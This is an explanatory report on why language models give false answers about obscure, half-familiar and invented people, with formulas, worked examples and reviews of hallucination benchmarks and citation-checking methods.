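Benchmarks also differ in how they score hedged guesses. SyntHal counts "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as a false answer. *PhantomBench* told its judge to look for "sufficient uncertainty", so the same reply could count as declining to answer. Dasu and colleagues counted a reply as false if it warned that a package might not exist but wrote the code anyway, and such replies made up 19% of their false replies. Their judge agreed with human labels on 94% of outcomes, but only 67% of the time on whether a false reply was hedged, confident or something else.

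A model can also decline the question but make false claims about a related topic. The *PhantomBench* researchers read 64 replies that had been counted as declining and found such claims in 11. When asked about the train crash, Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-documented event had that name, then told a story about a derailment near Atlanta's airport. A tester who wants to catch these claims has to check the whole reply, not just the part about the name.

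### Newer models

Most of these rates are for models that their developers have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 is the strongest closed model in *PhantomBench*, and SyntHal's four main models date from 2024. Given how the larger models did, it's unclear whether newer models would have higher or lower rates.

Dasu and colleagues tested several open models from 2026, though only on code. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did best overall but still wrote ungrounded code for 31% of requests involving plausible but nonexistent packages and features. It told a user that an invented package for cleaning web input came from Microsoft. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest at 671 billion, treated the package as real in all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote ungrounded code for plausible inventions at almost the same rate with 20 billion parameters (79%)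 as with 120 billion (80%). The better scores didn't come from excessive caution, because only one of 1,547 replies to matching solvable tasks was a wrongful refusal.

For people's names, the closest thing to a current baseline is 5 to 20%, the share of made-up names that Wang and Song's models claimed to recognize. The figure might well be higher for a question that presupposes the person exists, such as where she took her doctorate.

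## Comparing moderately familiar names with unseen ones

Whether a model gives more false answers about people it knows little about than about invented people depends on how often it answers and how often its answers are right. Both rates tend to rise as a name becomes more familiar.

### When false answers rise with familiarity

Let f be a model's familiarity with an entity. Let a(f) be the chance that the model answers a question about the entity instead of declining, and c(f) the chance that an answer is correct. The share of questions that get a false answer is

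e(f) = a(f) × (1 − c(f))

If the model answers 70% of the questions and gets 40% of those answers right, it gives false answers to 42% of all the questions (0.7 × 0.6).

A higher a raises the rate of false answers and a higher c lowers it. The rate of change shows which effect is stronger. Writing a′ and c′ for how fast a and c change as familiarity increases,

e′ = a′(1 − c) − a c′

False answers become more common when this is positive, which is the same as

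a′/a > c′/(1 − c)

A small increase in familiarity raises the rate of false answers when the chance of answering grows by a larger proportion than the share of answers that are wrong falls. For example, if the chance of answering rises from 50% to 55%, a 10% relative increase, and the share of wrong answers falls from 80% to 76%, a 5% relative decrease, then the rate of false answers rises from 40% to 41.8%.

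Errors peak in the middle only if the inequality holds at low familiarity and fails at higher familiarity. If a model never declines, or declines equally often at every level, its a is constant and the left side is zero. Its errors then can't peak in the middle unless accuracy falls as familiarity rises.

A model's rate of false answers about unseen names also limits how much higher the rate can be for moderately familiar ones. A model almost never gets a question about an unseen person right, so its rate of false answers about unseen people is roughly the rate at which it answers. Gemma 3 12B gave false answers to 73% of *PhantomBench*'s questions about invented things. To exceed that rate on moderately familiar names, it would have to answer more than 73% of the questions about them and get fewer than 27% of its answers right. A model that gives false answers to only 5% of questions about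 unseen names has far more room for an increase.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. A model gets 100 questions about each of three groups of people, and the table also shows what share of users' questions are about each group.

| | Unseen | Moderately familiar | Famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 70 | 30 | 5 |
| Correct | 0 | 25 | 85 |
| False | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| False answers per question | 30% | 45% | 10% |
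| False answers per answer given | 100% | 64% | 11% |
| Share of users' questions | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Share of all false answers | 8% | 57% | 35% |

The model's rate of false answers per question is highest for moderately familiar people. Its rate per answer given is highest for unseen people, because everything it says about them is false. The rate per question is useful for deciding which questions to send to the model, and the rate per answer for judging an answer it has already given about an obscure person. Many benchmarks report only one of these rates, and the rate per answer can fall steadily as familiarity increases even when the rate per question has a clear peak.

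Wrong answers are most frequent for moderately familiar people because the chance of answering and the share of answers that are wrong change by different factors. From unseen to moderately familiar people, the chance of answering rises by a factor of 2.3, from 30% to 70%, while the share of answers that are wrong falls by a factor of only 1.6. From moderately familiar to famous people, the chance of answering rises by a factor of 1.4, while the share of answers that are wrong falls by a factor of 6.

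The last row is each group's rate per question multiplied by its share of users' questions. Out of every 100 questions, the model gives 1.5 false answers about unseen people, 11.25 about moderately familiar people and 7 about famous ones, or 19.75 in all. Over a third of the errors are about famous people because users ask about them so often.

Partial familiarity causes an estimated 19% of the false answers, although 57% of them are about moderately familiar people. The model answers 45 of every 100 questions about these people falsely, but it would still have answered 30 falsely if it had treated them as strangers. The other 15 come to 3.75 of the 19.75 false answers, or 19%. Even this estimate may include errors about facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve.

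### How much depends on declining

Two models can give the same number of correct answers but very different numbers of false ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which uses a database of linked facts to test what models know about entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama described 30% falsely and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the time and Gemma less than 3%. The researchers infer that the two models know the same amount. Llama may know more, since it got as many right in fewer attempts and may have declined to describe some entities it could have described correctly.

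Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, tested 13 models on 5,000 questions written from Wikipedia articles. They published the share of questions each model declined and the share of its answers that were wrong or unverifiable. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of wrong answers gives the last column here, for four of the models:

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong, per answer | Wrong, per question |
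|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 27% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 45% | 43% |

The smallest Llama model gave the fewest wrong answers per question, although nearly half of its answers were wrong. GPT-4o gave the most wrong answers per question but also got the most questions right (53%).

Bang and colleagues also sorted the articles into ten equal groups by how central each one is in Wikipedia's network of links, a rough measure of how often its subject appears in training text. Llama 3.1 405B gave more correct answers about more central articles, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed fairly constant. This suggests that it answered more questions about well-known subjects, so it may have given more false answers about them than about obscure ones. GPT-4o, which rarely declined to answer at any level,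 made more errors on obscure subjects, as the formula predicts for a model that answers almost everything.

The Llama result is an interpretation of an approximate pattern, and a small improvement in accuracy would cancel the rise. All the questions came from articles that Wikipedia editors had marked as good, so none concerned an unseen subject. The results still show that a model can decline to answer less and less often as subjects become better known, without its answers becoming much more reliable.

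Li and Shi found a similar trend in how often models declined to answer about people, products and papers. The models often replied "unknown" about groups of entities that few of the 36 models recognized, and almost never about the best-known groups. But some models never declined and always wrote a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person. Averaging all the models would therefore combine those whose confabulation may peak at moderately familiar names with those whose confabulation can't.

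### Ten levels of popularity

The study in which Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 also includes the most detailed comparison of invented names with real ones at many levels of popularity. It uses the names of Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities. For each of these four kinds, Brzezinka took 300 real entities with articles on the Polish Wikipedia, ranked them by a year's pageviews and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles. Brzezinka then added 60 invented names of each kind, chosen to be about as long, in word fragments, as the real ones, for a total of 1,440 names.

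Brzezinka recorded internal familiarity signals from twelve models as they processed the names. Only the largest model in each of four families also answered questions, which covered about 240 of the real names (only about 24 per decile) and about 80 of the invented ones. Each of these models gave five answers per name, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers about real names.

Three of the four models never declined. For Bielik-11B, the Polish model from Brzezinka's earlier study, correct answers rose from 6% in the least popular decile to 68% in the most popular, so false answers fell from 94% to 32%. Qwen3-14B got few names right at any level, reaching only 16% in the top decile. PLLuM-12B, whose developers trained an existing model further on Polish text, reached 43% in the top decile and did poorly below it. None of the three gave false answers more often about moderately popular names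 than about invented ones, as expected, because a model that never declines answers falsely about every invented name.

Gemma 4 is the only model in the group that could show a peak. It declined 533 of 1,200 requests about real names (44%) and 246 of 400 about invented names (62%). Both sets had the same mix of people and cities, which matters because Gemma rarely declined to describe a real city. When it did answer about a real name, it was mostly wrong about 90% of the time. It therefore gave a false answer to roughly half of all requests about real names, compared with 38% for invented ones.

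If those figures are right, Gemma must have given more false answers at some level of popularity than it gave about names it had never seen. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the theory, but it is weak. The gap is about 11 percentage points, and with only 80 invented names it could be due to chance. The judge also marked an answer about a real person wrong if it contained a factual error, so some of the answers marked wrong identified the right person.

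The study doesn't show where the peak would be, because Brzezinka reports Gemma's refusals for all real names together and not by decile. All of Gemma's answers were wrong in the least popular decile, and 25% were right in the most popular. This improvement should have raised Gemma's overall score, but the score stayed flat across the deciles. The judge usually counted a refusal as correct, so Gemma probably declined less often as names became more popular. By the formula, it gave more false answers about the most popular names than about the least popular if its chance of answering rose by more than a third, for example from 50% to over 67%.

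In the earlier test on 42 athletes per group, Gemma declined more often for obscure athletes than for invented ones, so it gave false answers for at most 19% of the obscure athletes and about 36% of the invented ones. But the famous athletes may have been only slightly familiar to Gemma. It answered for about 76% of them, and if 75% of those answers were wrong, as in the top decile of the larger set, it gave false answers for about 57%, more than for either other group. The names that are only slightly familiar to Gemma may therefore include people most Poles know well.

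Gemma's internal signals also don't fit a simple version of the theory well. A probe trained on its activations separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.87, but among the real names, the probe's score had a correlation of only 0.09 with popularity, compared with 0.57 in Bielik-11B. If this signal determined whether Gemma answered, it should answer questions about obscure athletes nearly as often as questions about famous ones, yet it declined most of those about obscure athletes. Something else that varies with popularity must affect whether it declines.

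### Invented businesses in real places

Bang and colleagues also tested models on invented names. Three models took turns making up businesses in 90 cities and events in 90 countries, and the researchers discarded any name that turned up in a web search. They then asked the tested models about the remaining names, for example by requesting information on a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Any reply that treated the business or event as real counted as an error.

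The researchers sorted the cities and countries into three groups by how often their names occur in a large collection of books. In the main text, they report that the models accepted invented names least often for places in the middle group, which would be evidence against a peak there. But in the appendix, they report that the models accepted them most often for those places.

Both passages give the same explanation. The researchers suggest that a model can detect that it has no relevant knowledge of an obscure place, and that it has enough knowledge of a well-known place to detect that the business or event doesn't exist. For places in between, it is unsure of its own knowledge, so it declines less and makes up more. This would make errors most common in the middle, so the statement in the main text is probably a mistake. But the explanation doesn't establish which of the two contradictory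 reports is correct, and the result shouldn't count for either side until the researchers correct it.

Even a confirmed peak here would have a different cause from the one in the worked example. The businesses don't exist, so every answer is false, and the rate of false answers is the rate at which the model answers at all. A peak would mean that the model declines more often for famous places than for moderately known ones. It might decline because a supposed earthquake in France is missing from what it learned about France. The same check wouldn't work for the physicist, because she exists, and a model that never learned her university has no reason to suspect the question. The test also varies only how familiar the place is, not how familiar the invented name is.

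### What the other comparisons can settle

Several larger studies relate errors to how often an entity occurs in text, but each omits at least one part of the comparison. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) took the 5,000 most frequent entities in a collection of documents, divided them into ten groups by frequency and asked language models to introduce about 100 from each. The rate of false statements changed in steps across the groups, with three levels, and was high for most of the less frequent entities. Since even the least frequent group came from the top 5,000, the study did not cover rare or invented names.

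*COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness, that questions about obscure entities may simply be harder. Each of its 283,000 pairs applies the same multiple-choice question to a well-documented entity and a sparsely documented one, for example two universities. All the models tested did worse on the sparsely documented entity. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 86%, and that of Llama 3 8B, given a few example questions, fell from 76% to 61%. This is good evidence that c rises with exposure. However, the models had to choose one of four answers, so the study provides no evidence about a. It also left out entities between the two extremes.

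*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could supply the codes for medical concepts in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. It reports a correlation of −0.04 between how common a concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented its code. Exposure could still matter, because this correlation measures how well a straight line fits and can be close to zero when errors rise and then fall. A few extremely common concepts can also dominate it. Because discharge summaries are private, a concept's frequency there may differ from its frequency in the public text that models learn from.

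When a model never declines to answer, partial familiarity with a name doesn't make false answers more common. Bielik, Qwen and PLLuM gave fewer false answers about real names than about invented ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a Llama model that always answered was wrong less often about more popular subjects.

Models that do decline may give false answers most often about moderately familiar names, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Llama 3.1 405B answered more often as subjects became better known, with little gain in accuracy, and Gemma 4 probably gave more false answers about real names than about invented ones. Both results depend on combining published totals, and the test on athletes found fewer false answers for obscure names than for invented ones. None of these studies measured both how often a recent commercial model declines and how often it is right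 about the same unseen, half-known and famous people.

Such a test needs more names than Brzezinka's 42 athletes per group. In the worked example, the rate of false answers rises from 30% for unseen people to 45% for moderately familiar ones. At the usual 5% significance level, a test with about 160 names per group has an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while a test with 42 per group has about a 30% chance. Asking about one name five times gives less information than asking about five names once each, because a model that declines a question once will often decline it again.

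The names should cover several levels of familiarity between unseen and famous, because nobody knows beforehand where a given model's confabulation rate would peak. If a tester pools the physicist with a minor television actor, low rates at one level may hide a peak at another.

### Confidence is a separate matter

The formula counts a false answer the same whether the model is nearly certain of it or barely prefers it to the alternatives. The difference matters because readers are more likely to check a hesitant answer, and because errors made with high confidence can't be caught by looking for low confidence. Confidence and the error rate can also change differently as names become more familiar.

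*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examined this with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers scored every option's popularity from 0 to 1 by its Wikipedia pageviews. They gave 22 open models six versions of each question, each with different wrong options, and measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. Confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, but accuracy fell from 0.45 when that option scored 0.3 or less to 0.03 when it scored above 0.7.

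Much of that collapse comes from the design of the questions. The correct answers are mostly obscure, and in the largest of the four question sets, only 7% of them have a popularity score above 0.7. In two of the six versions, all the wrong options are more popular than the correct one, and in another, the correct answer is "None of the above", which has a popularity of zero. In these three versions, a model that picks a very popular option is almost certain to be wrong, regardless of why it picked that option.

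Comparing versions of the same questions better tests whether popular names attract models. On one set of multi-step questions, replacing random wrong options with the most popular ones barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3 8B (44.9% to 45.5%) and raised that of Gemma 2 9B from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names can be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question. Stronger models lost accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Popular wrong options therefore seem to mislead some models, but by several percentage points rather than the 42 points between the extremes of popularity.

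They also tried to determine whether models choose popular wrong options because they are drawn to them or because they don't know the answer. Five models first answered the questions without seeing any options, and the researchers kept the questions each model got right. When the models saw the same questions with popular wrong options, they chose correctly only 52% of the time, and 99.8% of their errors were options more popular than the correct answer. The 99.8% figure is uninformative because every wrong option in that version was supposed to be more popular. The 52% figure shows that models often fail to choose an answer they have just produced, but the researchers would need to test the same questions with obscure wrong options to show that popularity is the reason.

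The "None of the above" version comes closest to giving models a way to decline. On average, they chose that option 11% of the time, even though it was always correct. They chose the most popular name 34% of the time, and the other 55% went to two unpopular names, an average of about 27% each. So the models clearly avoided "None of the above" but only modestly preferred the popular name to the unpopular ones.

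*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a reason to doubt that fame alone misleads models. Models chose between two scientists, and the wrong one was more famous in 61% of the questions. In every setting tested, models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. In one setting, Claude's error rate was 17% on those questions and 34% on the others. The researchers conclude that models are misled by specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or an award.

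In some tests, models are less confident about entities they have seen less often. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-4o how uncertain it was about the correct answers, its average uncertainty score was 14 for well-documented entities and 31 for sparsely documented ones. For open models, they measured how improbable the question and its correct answer were together according to the model, and this was also higher for obscure entities. That measure is harder to interpret because an unusual name is improbable text no matter how much the model knows about the entity.

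Abdallah and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the answer it chose, which was often wrong, while Zong and colleagues measured its uncertainty about the truth. A model can be less sure of the truth about an obscure person and still be quite sure of a false answer.

The same distinction appears in *DECK* (2026), which classifies false answers by whether a model repeats them when asked again and by how confident it is. For popular subjects in PopQA, the most common errors were "entrenched" ones, which the model repeats with high confidence. These made up 53% to 87% of the errors, depending on the model, but the sample was only 45 questions, and only Llama 3 8B's result clearly differed from the overall pattern. For rare subjects, the most common errors, at 38% to 50%, were answers that changed between attempts. Even there, models sometimes repeated a wrong answer because they fell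 back on the most common answer to that kind of question, such as a typical occupation. Asking a model the same question several times should therefore expose many of its errors about obscure people, but not the ones it repeats.

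## Sorting wrong answers by cause

If a model gives more false answers about half-known people than about invented ones, familiarity probably causes some of those errors, but the comparison doesn't show which. A tester has to examine the errors one at a time and sort them by four causes: total ignorance, partial familiarity, retrieval failure and misleading association. In a misleading association, the model answers with something else it has learned to connect with the name, such as the city where a politician built his career when asked for his birthplace.

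### Checking one answer

Suppose a chat assistant says a physicist earned her doctorate at Heidelberg, when she earned it at Bologna. The tester keeps web search off and asks the same question ten more times, each in a new conversation. If the answers vary among Heidelberg, Munich and Geneva, the assistant probably has no particular answer stored. If it names Heidelberg every time, it may have learned a connection between her and Heidelberg, or Heidelberg may just be its usual guess for physicists.

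Next, the tester rephrases the question, for example as a sentence to complete, as a request for a short CV, or in reverse ("Which particle physicists took their doctorates at Bologna?"). If the model reliably links the person to Bologna in some wordings, it has stored the fact. Letting the model think before it answers can also bring out a stored fact. But Calderon and colleagues found that models sometimes reach a right answer by thinking even when they haven't stored the fact, so a single success is weak evidence of storage.

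The tester then asks for other facts about her that can't be guessed from her name and field, such as her employer or a paper she led. Several right answers mean that the model has learned a fair amount about her. If it gets none right, it has learned either nothing about her or only a little, and counting how often her name appears in public text helps to tell which.

Finally, the tester asks where twenty invented physicists with similar names took their doctorates. If the model declines for eighteen of them, something about the real physicist's name probably made it answer. If it answers for eighteen, it would probably have answered about her even if it had never seen her name. If it names Heidelberg for half of the invented physicists, Heidelberg is its default answer. If it names Bologna for one in thirty, a single "Bologna" among thirty replies about the real physicist is probably luck.

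The table shows which cause each pattern of results suggests. A wrong answer counts as linked to the entity if the two appear together in several documents and the model doesn't give the same answer for invented names.

| Right answer in other wordings? | Other facts the model knows | Wrong answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any number | Linked to the entity | Misleading association |
| Yes | Any number | Not linked | Retrieval failure |
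| No | Several | Linked to the entity | Misleading association |
| No | Several | Not linked | A gap in the model's knowledge of a familiar entity |
| No | Few or none, but public text mentions the entity | Either | Partial familiarity |
| No | None, and no text mentions the entity | Either | Total ignorance |

For half-known people, a link doesn't change the label, because the model may have only a field and some colleagues to build on. The gap in the fourth row belongs to none of the four causes. It needs its own row because the model knows the entity well, but a tester might otherwise count the gap as partial familiarity.

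### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a version of the rephrasing check that works on thousands of questions. Each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered every question six times, once with its most probable words and five times with some randomness. If none of the six answers was right, the researchers counted the question as one the model didn't know. If all six were right, they asked again with a changed prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

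The models made errors on 4 to 24% of the questions they knew when the prompt changed in one of four ways. One version told the model to be factual, and another made the request in the voice of an invented character. A third opened with a misspelled story about two students sitting a test, and the last showed the model three other questions with wrong answers. Errors were most common after the wrong examples, but even the instruction to be factual led to errors on 4 to 12% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be factual.

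The researchers then added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text and repeated the questions. This corrected 9 to 51% of the errors despite knowledge, but only about 1 to 3% of the errors from ignorance. The models had answered the questions in the first group correctly six times out of six, so almost any change to the prompt might have restored some correct answers. The added instruction corrected 17 to 34% of the errors despite knowledge even when the original prompt had already asked for factual answers, which suggests the change of wording mattered at least as much as the request. The reason doesn't matter much for sorting errors, because the right answer came back far more often when the model had it stored.

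Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, relied on rewording alone. Llama 2 7B correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But when they asked for his professional field and began the answer with "It is", the model replied that the biographical information didn't make this clear. They counted a fact as known if the model got it right in one wording and wrong in another. This rule is looser than six out of six and counts lucky guesses as knowledge. They also sorted about 200 errors by hand into wrong entities, uncertain replies and irrelevant ones. The mix was nearly the same at four levels of Wikipedia traffic, so the type of error didn't indicate how obscure the subject was.

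The method of Simhi, Herzig and colleagues can't identify partial familiarity, because it tests only whether the model knows the answer. The model would get the question about the physicist's doctorate wrong all six times, and it would do the same for an invented physicist. It would often also fail on a fact that it has stored but can't retrieve directly. The ignorance label therefore covers at least three causes. The researchers also left out every question that a model got right one to five times. Including them would help measure uncertain knowledge of a fact, but it wouldn't show whether the model recognizes the name.

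The results also have to come from the model under study, because models differ in which questions they get wrong. Among questions whose answers two models both knew, both models missed only 10 to 36% of those that at least one missed.

### Repeated answers and confident ones

Repeating the question is the easiest check, but it shows only whether the answer changes. *DECK* also sorts wrong answers by confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigns to the answer's words. A confident answer that changes between attempts is "Drift", and one that stays the same is "Entrenched". An unconfident answer that changes is "Confabulation", a narrower use of the word than usual, and one that stays the same is "Knotted". For each model and question set, the researcher chose the cutoffs that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

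The type of error determines which method would catch it. Asking the question again exposes Drift and Confabulation, and checking for low probabilities exposes Confabulation and Knotted answers. Entrenched errors pass both tests, so finding them requires an outside check, such as a different company's model or a reference source.

The table gives results for 45 PopQA questions about popular subjects, which had at least 10,000 monthly pageviews, and 115 about rare subjects, which had at most 100.

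| Model | Popular subjects: Entrenched | Rare subjects: Confabulation | Rare subjects: Entrenched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 38% | 31% |

The percentages cover all questions in each group, including those the models answered correctly, so they aren't shares of errors. A model usually gives a correct answer about a famous person confidently and repeatedly, and such answers may account for much of the first column. The figures for rare subjects are a better guide to errors, since models get most questions about them wrong.

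A model can answer consistently even when there is no fact behind the answer, so repetition doesn't prove that it has learned anything about the subject. *DECK* includes 500 questions that have no known answer, and Llama 3 8B's replies to 62% of them were Entrenched. The figures for the other two models are less informative because the consistency measure gave every reply the same value. A model may be repeating a default answer, which testing it on the invented names would reveal.

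A model's confidence doesn't reliably show whether it knows the answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked only at errors on questions that a model had otherwise answered correctly every time. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and how much the answer's meaning varied between attempts. They set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors counted as certain. Chat training made this worse. About a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

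A tester can't tell from a wrong answer's confidence and repetition whether the model has a stored fact it failed to use, a false belief or only a habit.

### Errors that depend on the name

If the model's weights are available, a tester can check directly whether a wrong answer depends on the entity's name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* did this by blocking the model's attention to the name, so that the final prediction could not use it, and measuring how much the next-word probabilities changed.

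Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago. It has learned to associate Obama with Chicago, so blocking his name should change the prediction a lot. If the model says that an unknown woman was born in Portland, blocking her name should change little, because the answer came mostly from the rest of the sentence. The researchers classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

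They asked 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associations accounted for 16% of its errors. For Mistral 7B, the share was 14%. LLaMA's share depended heavily on how popular the person was. For the least popular people, 1% of its answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated ones, so associations accounted for about 1% of the errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so the share was 14/(14 + 34), or about 29%.

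These shares don't measure how many errors are due to partial familiarity. Associated errors were most common for the people the model knew most about. A model that answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace may know a great deal about him. Errors about half-known people can also easily be unassociated. LLaMA may recognize the physicist's name from forty author lists, but those lists contain no hint of her father's name, so blocking her name might barely change its guess at his.

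A model could make an associated error even about a name it has never seen. If it guesses a Polish first name for the father of somebody with a Polish surname, the answer depends on the surname, although the model has learned nothing about the family.

The results also depend on the dividing line, which is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below it, and a wrong answer that depended on the name just as much as they did would count as unassociated. A lower line would raise both the 1% and the 29%.

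Asking the same question repeatedly helped tell the two types of error apart. The researchers sampled five replies to each question and measured how well the replies agreed. Agreement separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with only 0.62 for associated errors. A misleading association is thus an unlikely cause when the physicist's university changes with every attempt.

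### Popular answers and linked answers

Blocking attention requires the model's weights. With a closed model, a tester can still examine the wrong answer and its relation to the entity. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared wrong answers with the correct ones. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article, and association by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

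About 40 to 70% of the wrong answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that the researchers call ChatGPT, were more popular than the correct answer, depending on the kind of question. About 20 to 40% appeared together with the subject more often than the correct answer did. The researchers conclude that wrong answers tend to be popular entities or ones connected with the subject. For example, a model might name a film's producer as its director.

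The evidence for popularity as a cause is weaker than the range suggests. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, the wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. Only the basketball questions show a strong bias toward popular answers. In those, the typical wrong city had articles in 186 languages and the typical right one in 75. For films, the right director was typically more popular, with articles in 21 languages compared with 5 for the wrong one.

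The basketball result also looks more like guessing than like a misleading association. GPT-3.5 kept naming the same cities, so only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong directors and performers. It would probably name those cities for invented players too.

The evidence for association is better. At least half of the wrong directors appeared with the film in two or more Wikipedia documents, whereas a randomly chosen director would hardly ever appear with it in even one. GPT-3.5 was also more confident in wrong answers that appeared with the subject more often, with correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The correlations were weaker in the other five models, from 0.14 to 0.46. The relationship was mostly absent for basketball players, probably because players and cities seldom appear together.

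*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested how popularity and association affect a model's choice between two people. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as choices. A model might pick Einstein because he is associated with relativity, even though the description excludes him.

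Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% wrong, and six of the eight settings had no errors. The models could therefore follow the descriptions but had trouble recalling and comparing what they knew.

The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. This version of the check on other facts needs only two extra questions. Each model got both questions right in 36 to 80% of its errors and both wrong in at most 5.5%. Ignorance of both scientists therefore explains few of these mistakes.

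Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame doesn't explain these errors either. The researchers infer that links between a person and an attribute cause them. They had no access to the models' training data, so they couldn't measure this by counting how often a scientist appeared with an attribute. Other explanations for failing to use a known fact remain possible.

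The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they seem to have found different kinds of error. GPT-3.5 seems to fall back on famous cities when it has learned almost nothing about a player's birth, while the errors in the scientist test came mostly from models that had learned the relevant facts but used them badly. A wrong answer that is famous but unconnected to the entity is therefore a sign of missing knowledge, while one with a specific link to the entity is better evidence of a misleading association. The scientist test offered only two names, so it can't show how often models fall back on famous answers when they can answer freely.

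### The share due to partial familiarity

None of these studies can be used to estimate what share of false answers comes from partial familiarity. LLaMA-3-8B answered every question, so a familiar name can't explain why it answered instead of declining. The scientist test used recent commercial models, but all the scientists had Wikipedia articles. In 20 to 59% of the errors, the model got one of the two separate questions right and the other wrong. That is incomplete knowledge of well-documented people, which is different from recognizing a name but knowing almost nothing about the person.

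To make the missing measurement, a tester would take one recent model that sometimes declines to answer and ask it the same questions about unseen and half-known people. The tester would also reword every question about a half-known person, including those the model declined, to check whether the model had stored the answer. Suppose the model gets 25 of 100 questions about half-known people right, answers 45 falsely and declines 30, and gives false answers to 30% of the same questions about invented people. Suppose also that rewording shows it had stored the answers to 15 of the 45 questions it got wrong and to none of the 30 it declined.

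These 15 false answers come from retrieval failures or misleading associations. Setting them and the 25 correct answers aside leaves 60 questions whose answers the model doesn't hold. It answered 30 of those falsely. At its rate for invented people, it would have answered 18 of the 60, so familiarity added the other 12 false answers, or 27% of the original 45.

The tester has to drop every question with a stored answer, not only the retrieval failures, because the questions about invented people have no stored answers. The result would be too high if rewording missed some stored facts. It would be too low if familiarity also made the model decline questions it would have answered about a stranger, since those refusals would hide part of the effect. The 27% would apply only to questions about half-known people, and the share among all false answers also depends on how often users ask about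 such people.

The calculation also limits what a tester can conclude about the physicist's doctorate. If the model had not stored Bologna, her case is one of the 30, and there is about a 40% chance (12 in 30) that familiarity caused the false answer.

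## Checking for invented citations

Testers can check a model's references in bulk because several public indexes list most scientific papers, whereas none lists every physicist's doctorate. The parts of a reference that the model gets right also help show whether it had learned about the paper, only the author, or neither.

### Looking up each part

The parts to check are the title, the authors, the venue (a journal or conference), the year and the identifier. The title comes first, and because no index is complete, the tester should search several. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Software then measures how close the model's title is to the nearest real one. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used the formula

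similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

where "edits" is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. They treated a reference as suspect if no real title scored 0.9 or higher. In an 80-character title, swapping one seven-letter word for another leaves a similarity of at least 0.91, and swapping two can lower it to 0.83.

A low score is only a reason to look further. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, applied the same cutoff to 2.2 million references in papers from AI and computer security conferences. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references. About half referred to real papers, 19% referred to websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29% were wrong or untraceable. One of the wrong ones, "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", was a real paper by the same two authors with a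 much longer title, so the tester should also search by author and venue before calling a title invented.

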